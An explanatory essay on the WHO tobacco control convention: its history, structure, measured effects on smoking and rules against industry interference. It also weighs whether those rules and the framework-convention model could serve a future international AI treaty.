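# The WHO tobacco control convention as a model for an AI treaty

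## What is the tobacco convention, and what has it achieved?

The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control (FCTC) is an international treaty that commits governments to reducing tobacco use through measures such as taxes, smoke-free rules, health warnings, advertising bans and action against smuggling. The member states of the World Health Organization (WHO), the United Nations health agency, adopted it on 21 May 2003, the first time they had used WHO's power to make treaties. It entered into force on 27 February 2005. The FCTC now has 183 parties, home to about 90% of the world's population, according to *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment, liability* (2025), a notice from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. A party is a state, or a body such as the EU, that has ratified or acceded to the treaty and is bound by it. Signing alone does not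 make a state a party, so the United States, which has signed but never ratified, is not one.

Some advocates of a global AI treaty cite the FCTC as a precedent. Whether it is a good one depends partly on how the treaty works and partly on whether it has reduced smoking. The evidence that it has is more mixed than its reputation suggests.

A framework convention is a treaty that sets goals, general duties and institutions first and leaves much of the detail to later agreements. These are often protocols, more specific treaties that states must join separately. The aim is to bring governments into a standing forum while they still disagree about the details, or do not yet know what the details should be, and to negotiate the more demanding commitments there. The best-known example is the UN climate convention of 1992. Its parties did not agree on binding emission targets for rich countries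 until the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. The weakness of this approach is that a government can join the convention without ever accepting the later commitments.

Article 33 of the FCTC sets the rules for protocols (WHO, 2003). Any party may propose one. The conference of the parties (COP), the regular meeting where all parties run the treaty, tries to reach consensus on the proposal. If that fails, it may adopt the protocol by a three-quarters majority of those voting. Only parties to the FCTC may join a protocol, and it binds only those that join.

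### From mandate to treaty

The World Health Assembly, the annual meeting of WHO's member states, began the process in May 1995, when it asked WHO's Director-General whether an international instrument on tobacco was feasible. The request didn't specify a treaty, so the instrument could have been a set of guidelines or a declaration. In 1996 the Assembly chose a framework convention and told the Director-General to start developing one. Gro Harlem Brundtland, who became Director-General in 1998, made tobacco a priority and lobbied member states for a mandate to negotiate, which the Assembly gave in May 1999.

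That mandate covered "possible related protocols" as well as the convention, so the negotiators could have drafted both at once. In 2000 the Assembly told them to start with the convention. They met six times between October 2000 and 1 March 2003, chaired by two successive Brazilian ambassadors, and at the last session they postponed the discussion of protocols again. The Assembly adopted the convention unanimously that May. The convention had 168 signatories when the period for signature closed in June 2004. It received its fortieth ratification later that year and entered into force 90 days afterwards, on 27 February 2005.

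### Why the text came out stronger than planned

Tobacco rules were weak when talks on the convention opened. Huber and Arendt-Manning, two campaigners at Action on Smoking and Health in Washington, recall in *WHO FCTC* (2025) that in 2000 no country had comprehensive smoke-free policies or pictures on its health warnings. China, Germany, Japan, Russia, the United States and the tobacco companies did not support the convention, and WHO and the health officials in the talks had little experience of making treaties. The plan had been for a "general system of governance", but the final treaty includes percentages and deadlines.

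Shipton, in *Building Effective Coalitions for the Pandemic Accord*, credits a coalition of WHO's leadership, sympathetic states and campaign groups, who agreed on the treaty's purpose and pooled their resources. WHO and the sympathetic states controlled access to the negotiations, admitting a coalition of some 500 civil society organisations and keeping the tobacco industry out. The campaigners brought expertise that many governments lacked. Between 34% and 39% of state delegations at the six sessions had neither a lawyer nor a diplomat with treaty experience, and the organisations gave them seminars, briefings and draft text. Procedure also helped, because states negotiated partly in regional groups, where opponents were in the minority, and the process was so slow that there may not have been time to scrutinise some important topics at length.

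Consultants advised Philip Morris that it could not realistically stop the treaty but could influence its wording through friendly governments, according to internal papers cited in *Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, a page on the industry-tracking site Tobacco Tactics. Some opposing states put tobacco company representatives on their own delegations. But in 1998, as the treaty process was getting under way, litigation in the United States had forced the release of millions of internal industry documents. WHO went through them and found that companies had paid consultants to attack WHO. *The FCTC Turns 10* (Wipfli, 2016) recounts that WHO then barred the industry from the negotiations, even as an observer, apart from one public hearing. Campaigners also published a daily bulletin that gave an Orchid Award for the previous day's best intervention and a Dirty Ashtray Award for the worst,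 and governments were surprisingly sensitive to it.

Shipton's explanation interprets a single negotiation after the fact, and the coalition was helped partly by something it hadn't brought about, which was that nobody serious still disputed that smoking kills. Shipton points out that research on advertising bans was still divided at the time, yet the article on advertising is among the most detailed in the treaty. Certainty about the harm seems to have helped a less certain remedy get into the treaty.

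The reluctant states did win some concessions. In October 2002, negotiators moved six contested issues, including liability, funding and advertising, into separate informal talks. Under the final text, parties "shall consider" legislation on liability, and the COP had only to review whether a voluntary fund was necessary. The advertising ban has an exception for countries whose constitutions don't allow one.

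### A hybrid of framework and rulebook

The FCTC contains both general duties and specific ones, with percentages and deadlines that a pure framework convention would have left to protocols. The two kinds sometimes appear in the same article, and the verb usually distinguishes them. The table lists the main measures to reduce demand (tax, smoke-free places, warnings, advertising) and supply (illicit trade, alternatives for growers), along with liability and reporting.

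| Subject | What a party has to do | Deadline after joining |
|---|---|---|
| Tax (Article 6) | It "should" adopt tax and price measures "as appropriate"; it must report its tax rates | None |
| Smoke-free places (Article 8) | Protect people from smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | None |
| Packaging (Article 11) | Put rotating warnings on at least 30% of the main faces of the pack, and preferably 50% or more; stop misleading labels | Three years |
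| Advertising (Article 13) | Ban all advertising, promotion and sponsorship, or restrict them where the constitution rules out a ban | Five years |
| Illicit trade (Article 15) | Mark packs to show origin and destination; "consider" a system to track them | None |
| Growers and workers (Article 17) | Promote other livelihoods "as appropriate" | None |
| Liability (Article 19) | "Consider" legislation on civil and criminal liability | None |
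| Reports (Article 21) | Report to the COP on what it has done | Two years for the first report |

Article 5.3, which obliges parties to protect tobacco policy from the industry's interests, belongs with the firm duties that have no date.

A state cannot pick among these articles, because the treaty allows no reservations. After two years as a party, it can leave on a year's notice. Oversight is light. Parties send their reports to a secretariat, which passes them to the COP, helps poorer countries compile them and arranges the COP's meetings. According to Bettcher's *The WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control*, the COP meets every two years and reviews how the treaty is being implemented. Nobody has the power to inspect or punish a party. Two parties in a dispute must try to settle it by diplomacy, and arbitration is open only to those that have accepted it in advance.

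Country counts from 2007 and 2014 show little sign that the treaty's deadlines made governments act faster. *Implementation of key demand-reduction measures of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco* (Gravely, Giovino and colleagues, 2017) counted how many of 126 countries met WHO's highest standard on each measure in those two years. For advertising bans, which have a five-year deadline, the number rose from 4 to 16. For taxes, where the treaty says only what countries "should" do, it rose from 3 to 28, the same gain as for pack warnings (7 to 32). The comparison is rough because WHO's standards are not equally hard to meet. The top standard on advertising requires a ban on everything from billboards to brands in films, while the top standard on tax requires that tax make up at least 75% of the retail price.

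### Detail without a new treaty

The COP has added most of the later detail through guidelines, which set out how parties should carry out an article. The treaty requires the COP to propose guidelines for the articles on smoke-free places, product contents, packaging, education and advertising. A guideline needs no ratification and applies to every party as soon as governments adopt it at a COP, though it is not treaty text.

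The COP's guidelines on smoke-free places added a standard and a deadline without renegotiating the treaty. Article 8 sets no deadline and lets each party decide what counts as protection from tobacco smoke. The guidelines call for each party to adopt comprehensive smoke-free policies within five years of the treaty's entry into force for that party.

How far the guidelines bind parties is open to argument. The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *WHO FCTC Overview Guidelines 2026* (2026) argues that parties must take them into account, because the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties requires states to perform their treaties in good faith. This advocacy group's reading is fairly modest, since a government that departs from a guideline would have to explain why but would not automatically be in breach. The instruments can also matter domestically. An expert group's report to the COP, WHO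 FCTC's *Forward-looking tobacco control measures* (2025), cites a legal review which found that parties had won the vast majority of cases against their tobacco laws, and that the FCTC was an important part of the material before the courts.

The same report shows how far the COP can stretch the text. Article 2.1 encourages parties to go beyond the treaty's requirements but does not specify how. In 2024 the COP asked experts to describe ways of doing so, and they described sixteen. These include a ban on sales to anyone born after a certain date, a shrinking quota on manufacture and imports, very low nicotine limits, and a ban on cigarette filters.

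The eleventh COP (COP11), held in Geneva from 17 to 22 November 2025, shows some of the method's limits. Delegates from 160 parties attended. The official list, WHO FCTC's *Decisions* (2025), has fourteen entries. Nine concern matters such as the agenda, elections, observers and the budget. The other five deal with the forward-looking measures, liability, the environment, funding, and a call for smoke- and aerosol-free UN premises. The operative language is soft. On the environment, the COP invited parties "to consider comprehensive regulatory options" for product components, in PAHO's summary, and on liability it invited them to consider doing more to carry out Article 19. Delegates could not agree to ban plastic filters or to tighten the rules on marketing and cross-border trade in e-cigarettes and other new products. Sassmannshausen (2025), in *‘Unprecedented Levels of Industry Interference’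 Stalls Decisions on New Tobacco Products*, blames both the industry and stand-offs between countries. The next COP meets in Yerevan in 2027.

### The one protocol

The second step of the framework method, adding protocols, has produced only one treaty in more than twenty years, the Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products. The COP adopted it in 2012, and it entered into force in 2018. Smuggling was a natural subject for a protocol because cigarettes that leave one country untaxed turn up in another, and the convention had only required parties to have packs marked and to "consider" a tracking system.

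| Step | Year | Years since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Assembly asks whether an instrument is feasible | 1995 | |
| Assembly opts for a framework convention | 1996 | 1 |
| Assembly sets up the negotiating body | 1999 | 3 |
| Assembly adopts the FCTC | 2003 | 4 |
| FCTC enters into force | 2005 | 2 |
| COP adopts the illicit trade protocol | 2012 | 7 |
| Protocol enters into force | 2018 | 6 |

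It took 23 years to get from the first mandate to a working protocol, and more than half of that time came after the convention was in force. The protocol has 71 parties, fewer than two-fifths of the FCTC's total. The 2003 text also required parties to consider a protocol on cross-border advertising, but none exists.

The negotiators put most of the substance into the convention itself, and the COP added to it through guidelines, so the slow arrival of protocols did less harm than it might have. Without percentages in the convention, parties would have had very little to carry out for the first thirteen years. Philip Morris's consultants had told the company that the protocols would affect it more than the convention and should be its main focus, according to Tobacco Tactics. That was sensible advice about framework conventions in general.

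### Has smoking fallen because of it?

The share of people aged 15 and over who smoke fell from 27.8% in 1990 to 19.6% in 2019, according to estimates cited in *A cross-national analysis of demographic variation in daily smoking across 22 countries*. The number of smokers still rose, from 0.99 to 1.14 billion, because the population grew. These figures don't show whether the treaty reduced smoking, since the decline was under way well before 2003. Researchers have tried to isolate the treaty's effect, and the two most instructive attempts seem at first to contradict each other.

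Gravely and colleagues, three of whom worked for WHO, studied five measures: taxes, smoke-free laws, warnings, advertising bans and help with quitting. For each of 126 countries, they counted how many more of these measures met WHO's highest standard in 2014 than in 2007, and compared that number with the change in smoking prevalence between 2005 and 2015. Average prevalence fell from 24.7% to 22.2%. Each additional measure that met the highest standard was associated with a further fall of 1.57 percentage points, or 0.94 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 1.76) after adjustment for region, income and whether the country was party to the convention.

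Two years later, Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues (2019), in *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control on global cigarette consumption*, reported no significant effect worldwide. They used data on cigarette consumption per adult from 1970 to 2015 in 71 countries, covering over 95% of the world's cigarettes. They ran an interrupted time series, which fits the trend before an event and looks for a break after it. They also built a model that predicted each country's consumption from its economy, politics, tobacco industry and level of development, using the relationships that held before 2003. Global consumption had been falling since about 1985, and neither method showed it falling faster after the treaty. The result was the same when they moved the starting point to 1999, when the negotiating process began, or to the year each country became bound.

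The average combines opposite results for richer and poorer countries. By 2013, adults in high-income countries were smoking over 1,000 fewer cigarettes a year than the model predicted, while adults in low- and middle-income countries were smoking over 500 more. The time series is less clear about rich countries, and Europe is the only region where it shows a faster decline. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that rising incomes made cigarettes affordable to more people, and that companies may have moved their marketing to places with weaker rules. If so, the treaty could have pushed some smoking from one part of the world to another, but they did not test this possibility.

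The two results are compatible because the studies made different comparisons. Gravely and colleagues compared countries with one another to see whether smoking fell further in those that added more strong measures, while Hoffman and colleagues compared the world with its own past. A measure can work well without a detectable effect on the global trend if few governments adopt it, and few did. By 2014, 51 of the 126 countries had none of the five measures at the top standard, and only one had all five.

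The size of the gap can be worked out from Gravely's numbers. The 126 countries had 31 top-standard measures between them in 2007 and 131 in 2014, a gain of about 0.8 per country. At 0.94 percentage points per measure, that gain comes to roughly three-quarters of a point of the average 2.55-point fall. The simplest version of the model predicts a fall of 1.3 points even for a country that added no measures. An effect of three-quarters of a point would be hard to see in a world total that was already declining, especially while incomes in Asia were pushing it up.

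China's size probably explains less than it seems to. The country smokes 44% of the world's cigarettes, according to *Effects of global and domestic tobacco control policies on cigarette consumption per capita* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), so it dominates any global total, but it is only one of the 126 countries in Gravely's analysis. Hoffman and colleagues still found no effect when they reran their analysis without China and when they reran their model without population weights.

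Two studies bear on whether the treaty led countries to adopt these measures. In Gravely's sample, parties adopted significantly more of them between 2007 and 2014 and non-parties did not. But the sample included only ten non-parties, and, as the paper acknowledges, governments that care about smoking are more likely to join. Hiilamo and Glantz (2021), in *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures Specified in Framework Convention on*, accounted for countries' policies before ratification and their governments' capacity, and found that countries that had been parties for longer were more likely to have smoking bans and pictorial warnings. This is better evidence, but it is still observational.

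The most recent estimate is also the most favourable. In *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention for Tobacco*, Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues (2024) ran an interrupted time series on 170 countries, excluding China, and concentrated on people under 25, who are at the age when smokers start. Ten years after ratification, there were 24 million fewer young smokers than the earlier trend implied, and 2 million more people aged 45 to 59 had quit. The interval around the 24 million runs from 0.4 to 47.6 million, so the effect could be very small. Relative to the earlier trend, youth smoking fell most in low-income countries, while its decline slowed in high-income countries. This is nearly the reverse of what Hoffman and colleagues found. The two studies measured different outcomes (whether young people smoke at all, and cigarettes per adult), and Hoffman had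 data for only seven African countries, but nobody has properly reconciled the findings. In China, where state-owned companies supply most of the market, smoking among under-25s rose from 10.7% at ratification to 13.1% a decade later.

The studies do agree that the gains depend on what governments do after they ratify. Paraje and colleagues found that after ten years, youth smoking was 21.8% below its earlier trend in the 23 countries where the tax share of the cigarette price rose by at least 10 percentage points around the time of ratification, and 7.1% below it in the rest. They note that this does not prove the taxes caused the difference, since a government that raises taxes is probably trying harder in other ways too. In *The effects of tobacco control policies on global smoking prevalence*, Flor, Reitsma and colleagues (2021) estimate that there would have been about 100 million fewer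 smokers if 155 countries had adopted the strictest smoking bans, warnings and advertising bans in 2009, and raised the price of cigarettes to at least 7.73 international dollars.

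## How does the convention keep industry out of policy, and could the rule apply to AI companies?

Article 5.3 is a single sentence requiring parties, when they set and carry out tobacco control policy, to protect it from the industry's "commercial and other vested interests" by means that their own laws permit. It does not mention meetings, donations or delegations. A tougher earlier draft told parties to "avoid harmful interference by the tobacco industry". Jacob (2018), in *Administering the Mark of Cain*, recalls that many delegations found this too strong, particularly those whose constitutions give everyone with a lawful stake a right to take part. Jacob helped negotiate the treaty for the United States and has since become a harsh critic of how the COP uses Article 5.3.

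WHO's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 5.3*, which the COP adopted in November 2008, provide the practical detail. They start from the premise of a "fundamental and irreconcilable conflict" between the industry's interests and public health, because the industry sells a product that science has proved to be addictive and deadly. If every extra sale does harm, a health ministry and a cigarette company have nothing to agree on.

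Under the eight recommendations, governments should teach officials and the public about the harm of tobacco and the industry's tactics. They should meet companies only when regulation strictly requires it, and in public where possible. They should refuse partnerships and voluntary agreements with the industry, reject laws it has drafted, and keep people who work for it off the bodies that make policy. They should require companies to report their sales, lobbying and donations, and penalize them for false information. Governments should also stop endorsing the companies' charitable work, give the companies no tax breaks or other incentives, and treat state-owned tobacco firms like private ones. The recommendations apply to every branch of government and cover dealings with both the companies and groups that further the industry's interests.

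The guidelines only "encourage" parties to follow them, as far as national law allows. In 2014 a Dutch anti-smoking foundation sued its government for letting tobacco companies contribute to lawmaking, including at a private meeting with the finance minister. The court found no breach of Article 5.3. The government restricted contact with the industry anyway, which Jacob attributes to the publicity. A campaigners' index now ranks the Netherlands among the countries with the least industry interference.

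### Who gets into the room

Under two of the recommendations, parties should not appoint anyone who works for the tobacco industry, including staff of state-owned firms, to their COP delegations. Before the 2016 COP, the secretariat proposed refusing credentials to delegates with industry ties and making every delegate declare their interests. Several governments objected that Article 5.3 does not limit whom a state may send. In 2018 the COP settled on a milder rule, quoted in Tobacco Tactics' *FCTC Regulations on the Need to Protect Public Health Policies*. Each party now states, when it names its delegates, that it has observed Article 5.3 and been "mindful" of the two recommendations.

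The COP has been stricter with everyone else. Its original rules made meetings public by default, and industry staff came to watch. At the 2014 COP, Australia's delegate recalled large numbers of them in the audience at earlier sessions, and Uganda's said that some delegates had been unable to contribute with the companies present. The COP responded that year by creating a type of meeting that is open to governments and accredited organisations but closed to the public and the press. It has also refused accreditation to bodies that it thinks the industry could work through. In 2014 it turned down the World Farmers' Organisation after delegates from India and Kenya warned that the industry could use it in this way. According to Jacob, the COP has twice turned down Interpol, the international police organisation, because Interpol works with tobacco companies to track shipments.

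Jacob argues that all this has deprived the COP of the transparency that WHO demands of others. Most of the detailed work takes place in subsidiary bodies, and in 2016 the COP stopped keeping verbatim records of their debates, so outsiders cannot find out which governments pushed for a measure or why others opposed it. GSTHR (2025), a project that promotes vaping and other substitutes for cigarettes, points out that the COP has admitted only 28 non-governmental organisations as observers. The UN climate convention had admitted 3,782 by 2024, including business groups.

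Both critics have backers with a position on the issue. The Reason Foundation, a libertarian think tank in the United States, approached Jacob about the subject and supported the article. GSTHR has a grant from Global Action to End Smoking, formerly the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World. McHardy (2021), in *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*, reported that Philip Morris International was that foundation's only funder and that its budget was US$80 million a year. On the other side, Bloomberg Philanthropies pays for much of the campaigning and monitoring around the treaty. But the closed meetings and the short list of observers are facts regardless of who funds the critics, and the case of Interpol is hard to defend on public health grounds because the COP was trying to stop smuggling at the time.

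GSTHR's other complaint is about governments that own tobacco companies. China's state tobacco company sells 46% of the world's cigarettes, and Japan's government holds 37.5% of Japan Tobacco, yet both countries take part in the COP as full parties. Under the guidelines, governments that own a tobacco company should keep its staff off their delegations and separate tobacco policy from the company's management. Even if a government does both, its delegates still represent a state that profits from cigarettes. Article 5.3 was written with outside companies in mind, and it does not adequately address a conflict of interest inside the government.

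### How well it works at home

Most parties have done only part of what the guidelines recommend. Ralston, Bialous and Collin (2022), in *Firm foundation or neglected cornerstone?*, cite a 2017 analysis which found that governments had carried out 16% of the recommendations. In the parties' own reports for 2021, 73% said they had taken "some measures" in the previous three years. The WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025) reports that 44% of reporting parties limit unnecessary contact between officials and the industry. The 2021 question was much looser, so the lower figure does not show a decline. Only 129 of the 183 parties reported, so 44% is about 57 governments, less than a third of all parties.

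Interviews with officials help explain the gap. *Norms, rules and policy tools* (Ralston, Hirpa and colleagues, 2022) draws on 115 interviews in Ethiopia, India and Uganda, three countries with a comparatively good record. Health officials knew Article 5.3 and supported it. Officials in trade, finance and customs mostly agreed that the industry's interests conflict with public health, but few knew the rule or thought it applied to their work. One Ugandan trade official accepted the conflict and added that "you have to support the economy". Another official remembered getting a notice from the health department about not dealing with the industry, but couldn't remember its contents.

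Even officials who wanted to comply had few instructions on how to do so. Uganda's law allows contact with the industry only where it is "strictly necessary", and neither Uganda nor Ethiopia had issued guidance on what counts as necessary. India had a code of conduct, but it covered only health officials and largely repeated the wording of the guidelines.

WHO's *One Industry, Shared Playbooks, Uneven Defenses* (2026), a synthesis of six interviews with anti-smoking advocates, finds the same weakness in other regions and also in parliaments, where legislators may remain free to meet the industry even when ministries refuse. Peru made progress only after it put the rule in legislation that bound the whole government. Six campaigners are a small and partial sample, but their account fits STOP's *Government Efforts to Protect Policy from Tobacco Industry Interference Deteriorate* (2025), which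 lists 14 countries where members of parliament filed bills that favoured the industry, promoted such legislation or accepted industry input that delayed tobacco control.

STOP, a watchdog network within Bloomberg's tobacco programme, publishes the interference index jointly with a partner in Bangkok. Of the 90 countries also scored in 2023, 46 got worse and 34 improved. New Zealand dropped from 2nd place to 53rd after a new government reversed the country's tobacco policies. Campaign groups base the scores on public information, so a country may score worse because it publishes more about its meetings. Nobody has isolated the effect of Article 5.3 on the laws that governments pass or on smoking. McHardy notes that countries with effective tobacco control have often adopted such safeguards first, but governments that are serious about smoking would probably do both anyway.

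### The same rule for AI companies

Suppose an AI treaty had a clause worded like Article 5.3, and its COP copied the 2008 guidelines with AI companies in place of tobacco companies. The table covers the eight recommendations in order.

| Tobacco guideline | Equivalent for the COP of an AI treaty |
|---|---|
| Warn about the product and the industry's tactics | The secretariat publishes the known risks of frontier AI, what companies lobby for on each agenda item, and which trade bodies and research groups they fund |
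| Meet companies only when necessary, and openly | Delegates hear companies at public sessions; for any other meeting, they publish who came and what the company asked for |
| Refuse partnerships, voluntary agreements and industry drafts | Governments sign no joint declarations with companies and accept no treaty text that a company has written |
| Avoid conflicts of interest | Delegations and expert panels include no current company staff; delegates sell their shares in AI companies and declare past jobs |
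| Require accurate information | Parties make companies report training runs, safety tests, incidents and lobbying, and penalise false reports |
| Restrict "socially responsible" activities | The COP takes no company money or free computing; companies may not publicise their grants for safety research |
| Give no preferential treatment | Parties end subsidies and tax breaks for AI companies |
| Treat state-owned firms the same way | Staff of state-owned AI labs stay off delegations; the officials who oversee those labs do not set policy on the treaty |

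Governments currently sign voluntary agreements with AI companies. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promise outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). A government that applied the tobacco guidelines to AI would not have signed any version of the text, because the guidelines rule out all voluntary arrangements with the industry. The companies' involvement may not explain the weak wording, since the tobacco COP produced equally weak wording a year earlier without any tobacco company taking part.

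Anthropic's draft bill is closer to what the guidelines are meant to prevent. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential AI bill that the company had been circulating in the US Congress. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, 2026), the bill would have let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and would have overridden some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws, which it called "not precise enough". Under the tobacco guidelines, legislators should refuse such a draft outright. Publication alone was enough to get a concession here, which suggests that a duty to publish company drafts would achieve part of what a ban would achieve.

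### Is the conflict the same?

An Ethiopian official told Ralston and colleagues that public health policy aims to reduce the number of tobacco users to zero, while the industry wants to maximise its business. An AI treaty would probably not aim for zero users. People benefit from AI, for instance in medicine, and a catastrophe would hurt the companies too. The premise of an irreconcilable conflict is therefore false for most of what AI companies do.

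But a COP would spend much of its time on questions where the companies' interests do diverge from the public's. It would have to decide how dangerous a model must be before governments can hold it back, who tests it, and who pays if it does damage. A company racing its competitors gains from an early release, while other people bear much of the risk. An ordinary conflict of interest like this justifies safeguards without proof that the company is wicked, just as a judge who owns shares in a company steps aside from its case whether or not the company has done anything wrong.

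The recommendations on contact, conflicts of interest, disclosure and state-owned firms carry over fairly well to AI companies, but those on incentives and charity mostly do not. The guidelines justify the ban on incentives by saying that tobacco products are lethal, and they call corporate responsibility in the tobacco industry an "inherent contradiction". Government subsidies for AI drug discovery would not undermine an AI treaty, and it would be perverse to stop companies from publicising money they give to safety research. A ban on company funding for the treaty's conference of the parties would still make sense.

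Whether the rule suits AI companies also depends on the treaty's purpose. If the treaty banned a kind of system altogether, such as superintelligence, the companies trying to build that system would be in much the same position as tobacco companies under the FCTC. The case for keeping them out of policy-making would be much stronger than under a treaty on testing and incident reports.

WHO's approach to the food industry, where there is no consensus on how far companies' interests conflict with public health, may be a better model for the second kind of treaty. It gives officials a six-step procedure for deciding whether and how to deal with a company, rather than a presumption against contact. Ralston and colleagues consider the procedure more developed than anything available for Article 5.3, though no treaty obliges governments to use it.

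### Do regulators need the companies too much?

The most practical objection is that governments can't regulate frontier AI without the companies, which have the models, the test results and most of the people who understand them. Tobacco regulators also depend on companies for information, and the FCTC's approach is to require companies to disclose it. Tobacco Tactics lists the relevant COP decisions. Under guidelines from 2010, governments should require manufacturers to hand over the results of their own tests, and should reject confidentiality claims that would hide a product's contents from the authorities. The laboratories that check compliance must be independent of the industry. The protocol on illicit trade allows contact with companies only where the tracking system strictly requires it. Governments may charge companies for the costs, but may not delegate their own duties to them.

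Applied to AI, the rule would require a company to give government testers its results and access to its models, and could require it to pay for the testing. The company would not carry out the official tests or decide what counts as a pass. Governments could do all this without giving the company a say in the rules.

This reply is good but incomplete, because a regulator has to know what to ask for, and frontier models change far faster than cigarettes do. Regulators can get some of that knowledge by hiring from the industry, since the guidelines require applicants for policy jobs to declare past industry work but do not bar them. Some of it requires long technical conversations with the people who built the model. The *Handbook on the Implementation of WHO FCTC Article 5.3* (Sy, 2025) describes Canada's rules for meetings with the tobacco industry. At least two officials attend each meeting,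 they only listen, and the government publishes a summary. Such rules could work well for lobbying on a treaty but badly for testing a model, where engineers need a two-way discussion and some findings may be too dangerous to publish. An AI version would probably need separate rules for the two kinds of contact, and a way to keep lobbying out of the technical meetings.

It is also unclear how much disclosure achieves by itself. Ethiopia, Uganda, India and the Indian state of Karnataka all had rules on disclosing meetings with the tobacco industry, but Ralston and colleagues consider such rules the easy part and unlikely to transform how officials behave. The FCTC's guidelines combine disclosure with limits on contact, so the treaty does not provide a test of disclosure alone.

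The COP's rule on observers is the part that an AI treaty has most reason not to copy. If working with tobacco companies was enough to keep Interpol out, the same test would exclude any institute that examines AI models with a developer's cooperation, and a COP would most want to hear from those institutes. The AI industry is also harder to define. The tobacco COP has already had to extend its warnings to commercial interests in e-cigarettes, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Implementation of measures to prevent and reduce tobacco consumption* (2025). An AI treaty would have to decide which of the model developers, chipmakers, cloud providers and many businesses that use their products to count as industry. A rule limited to developers of frontier AI would at least cover only a small number of companies.

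Governments may find it harder to keep AI companies out of policy than tobacco companies. Article 5.3 has worked best in health ministries, whose purpose is opposed to the tobacco industry's, and worst in ministries that are supposed to promote business. AI policy often belongs to business ministries, or to defence ministries that want to buy the technology. An AI treaty would have no obvious equivalent of the health officials who have sustained Article 5.3.

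### Safeguards without a treaty

Governments could adopt most of these safeguards now. McHardy argues that a country can protect its policy from an industry without a treaty, because it decides for itself whom its officials meet and what they must disclose. McHardy's example is Uganda, which wrote Article 5.3 and its guidelines into a 2015 law. British American Tobacco challenged the law as discriminatory, and the Constitutional Court dismissed the case in 2019. McHardy writes that any country could set up the same system for another industry. Near-total limits on contact may not always be necessary, but transparency and the protection of policy apply everywhere, and officials who meet an industry should also hear from civil society.

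McHardy is concerned with alcohol, food and gambling, and assumes that stopping industry interference is largely a domestic matter. This is equally true of AI for rules on meetings, gifts and jobs. Canada could extend its tobacco rules to AI lobbyists without consulting other governments. Compulsory disclosure is different, because a small country has little power over a developer with no staff or servers there, and the developer could withdraw its product. Governments would have a better chance of getting test results if they asked for them together.

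## What do proposals for an AI framework convention take from it?

Several authors and at least one government have suggested a framework convention on AI, but their proposals take very little from the tobacco convention. The most detailed legal case mentions the tobacco convention once, in a footnote, and most advocates base their arguments on the climate convention instead. This is a little odd, because the tobacco convention has some of the features that the lawyers recommend.

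### The case for starting broad

Villalobos and Maas argue in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* that most proposals for new AI institutions rest on loose analogies and don't address how the treaty would be designed. They compare a framework convention with a piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate a separate, detailed treaty for each problem.

Proponents' main argument for an AI framework convention is political. If current trends continue, they expect the United States and its allies to agree on rules for model safety, while a group of developing countries, perhaps led by China, agrees on separate rules that stress sharing the benefits of AI. A framework convention could cover both subjects in terms vague enough for everyone to accept, and leave the details to protocols. States that joined would also know they had a seat in the later negotiations.

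Uncertainty is the other reason to start broad. When a technology is new, nobody knows enough to regulate it well, and by the time anyone does, it may be too entrenched to change. A detailed treaty written in a hurry could lock in the wrong rules for decades, because multilateral treaties are very hard to amend.

Villalobos and Maas argue that general duties usually set a minimum and no maximum, so ambitious governments can go further. This is their reply to the worry that vague duties achieve nothing, and they cite the FCTC in support. Article 6 of the FCTC says that a party's measures "may include" taxes, price policies and limits on duty-free sales, which leaves governments free to take other measures.

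The point is right, but Article 6 is a poor example of it. The article sets no upper limit on what parties can do, but it also requires very little of them, since almost everything in it is optional. The packaging rule would have been a better example, because it sets a firm minimum size for warnings and recommends larger ones. Article 2.1 supports the point directly, since it encourages parties to go beyond the treaty.

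Villalobos and Maas also admit that some governments will treat the minimum as the target, and cite the climate convention as an example. The tobacco record shows that some governments do this while others go further. Gravely and colleagues found that some raised tobacco tax to WHO's highest standard although the treaty hardly required it, while many others had none of the main measures at that level.

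*A Problem-Solving Approach to International AI Governance* argues instead for narrower regimes on discrete problems, such as autonomous weapons. If states negotiate about one problem at a time, they have less to bargain over and may agree sooner. Both sides could cite the FCTC, which uses many kinds of measure, from taxes to action on smuggling, but applies them all to one type of product. Villalobos and Maas want a single treaty to cover banned systems, safety standards, benefit-sharing, joint research and emergency response, among other things. The FCTC's subject matter is closer to that of the narrow regimes they argue against.

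### Where to put the hard commitments

Villalobos and Maas warn that a framework convention on AI could be ineffective, as many earlier ones have been, and they propose three remedies. The most important is a hybrid text, which would contain specific duties wherever states already agree and leave only contested subjects to protocols. They suggest bans on developing very advanced systems that can plan far ahead, that may be misaligned (pursuing goals their developers did not intend), or that people could easily misuse. An international institution would check compliance from the start. If states refused that, the treaty could at least set up a basic system that the COP could develop without a protocol.

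The FCTC comes close to this description. Its main text has deadlines and percentages, and its COP adds detail through guidelines. Yet Villalobos and Maas's example of a hybrid is the Basel Convention on hazardous waste, which regulated transport in detail and left liability for later. The tobacco treaty would have helped them more, because it shows that negotiators who set out to write a general framework can end up with a much firmer text.

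States may not agree on enough to write a hybrid treaty on AI. Villalobos and Maas point to UN General Assembly resolutions in favour of "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and to a growing view among governments and experts that some systems should be off limits. But agreeing on that phrase is much easier than agreeing to ban systems that plan far ahead, which companies are trying hard to build.

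Another remedy is to list in the convention the protocols that states must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. The FCTC has a weak version of this. Its parties had to consider a protocol on cross-border advertising, but they have never produced one. A firm duty to negotiate by a set date would put more pressure on governments, but they could still fail to agree.

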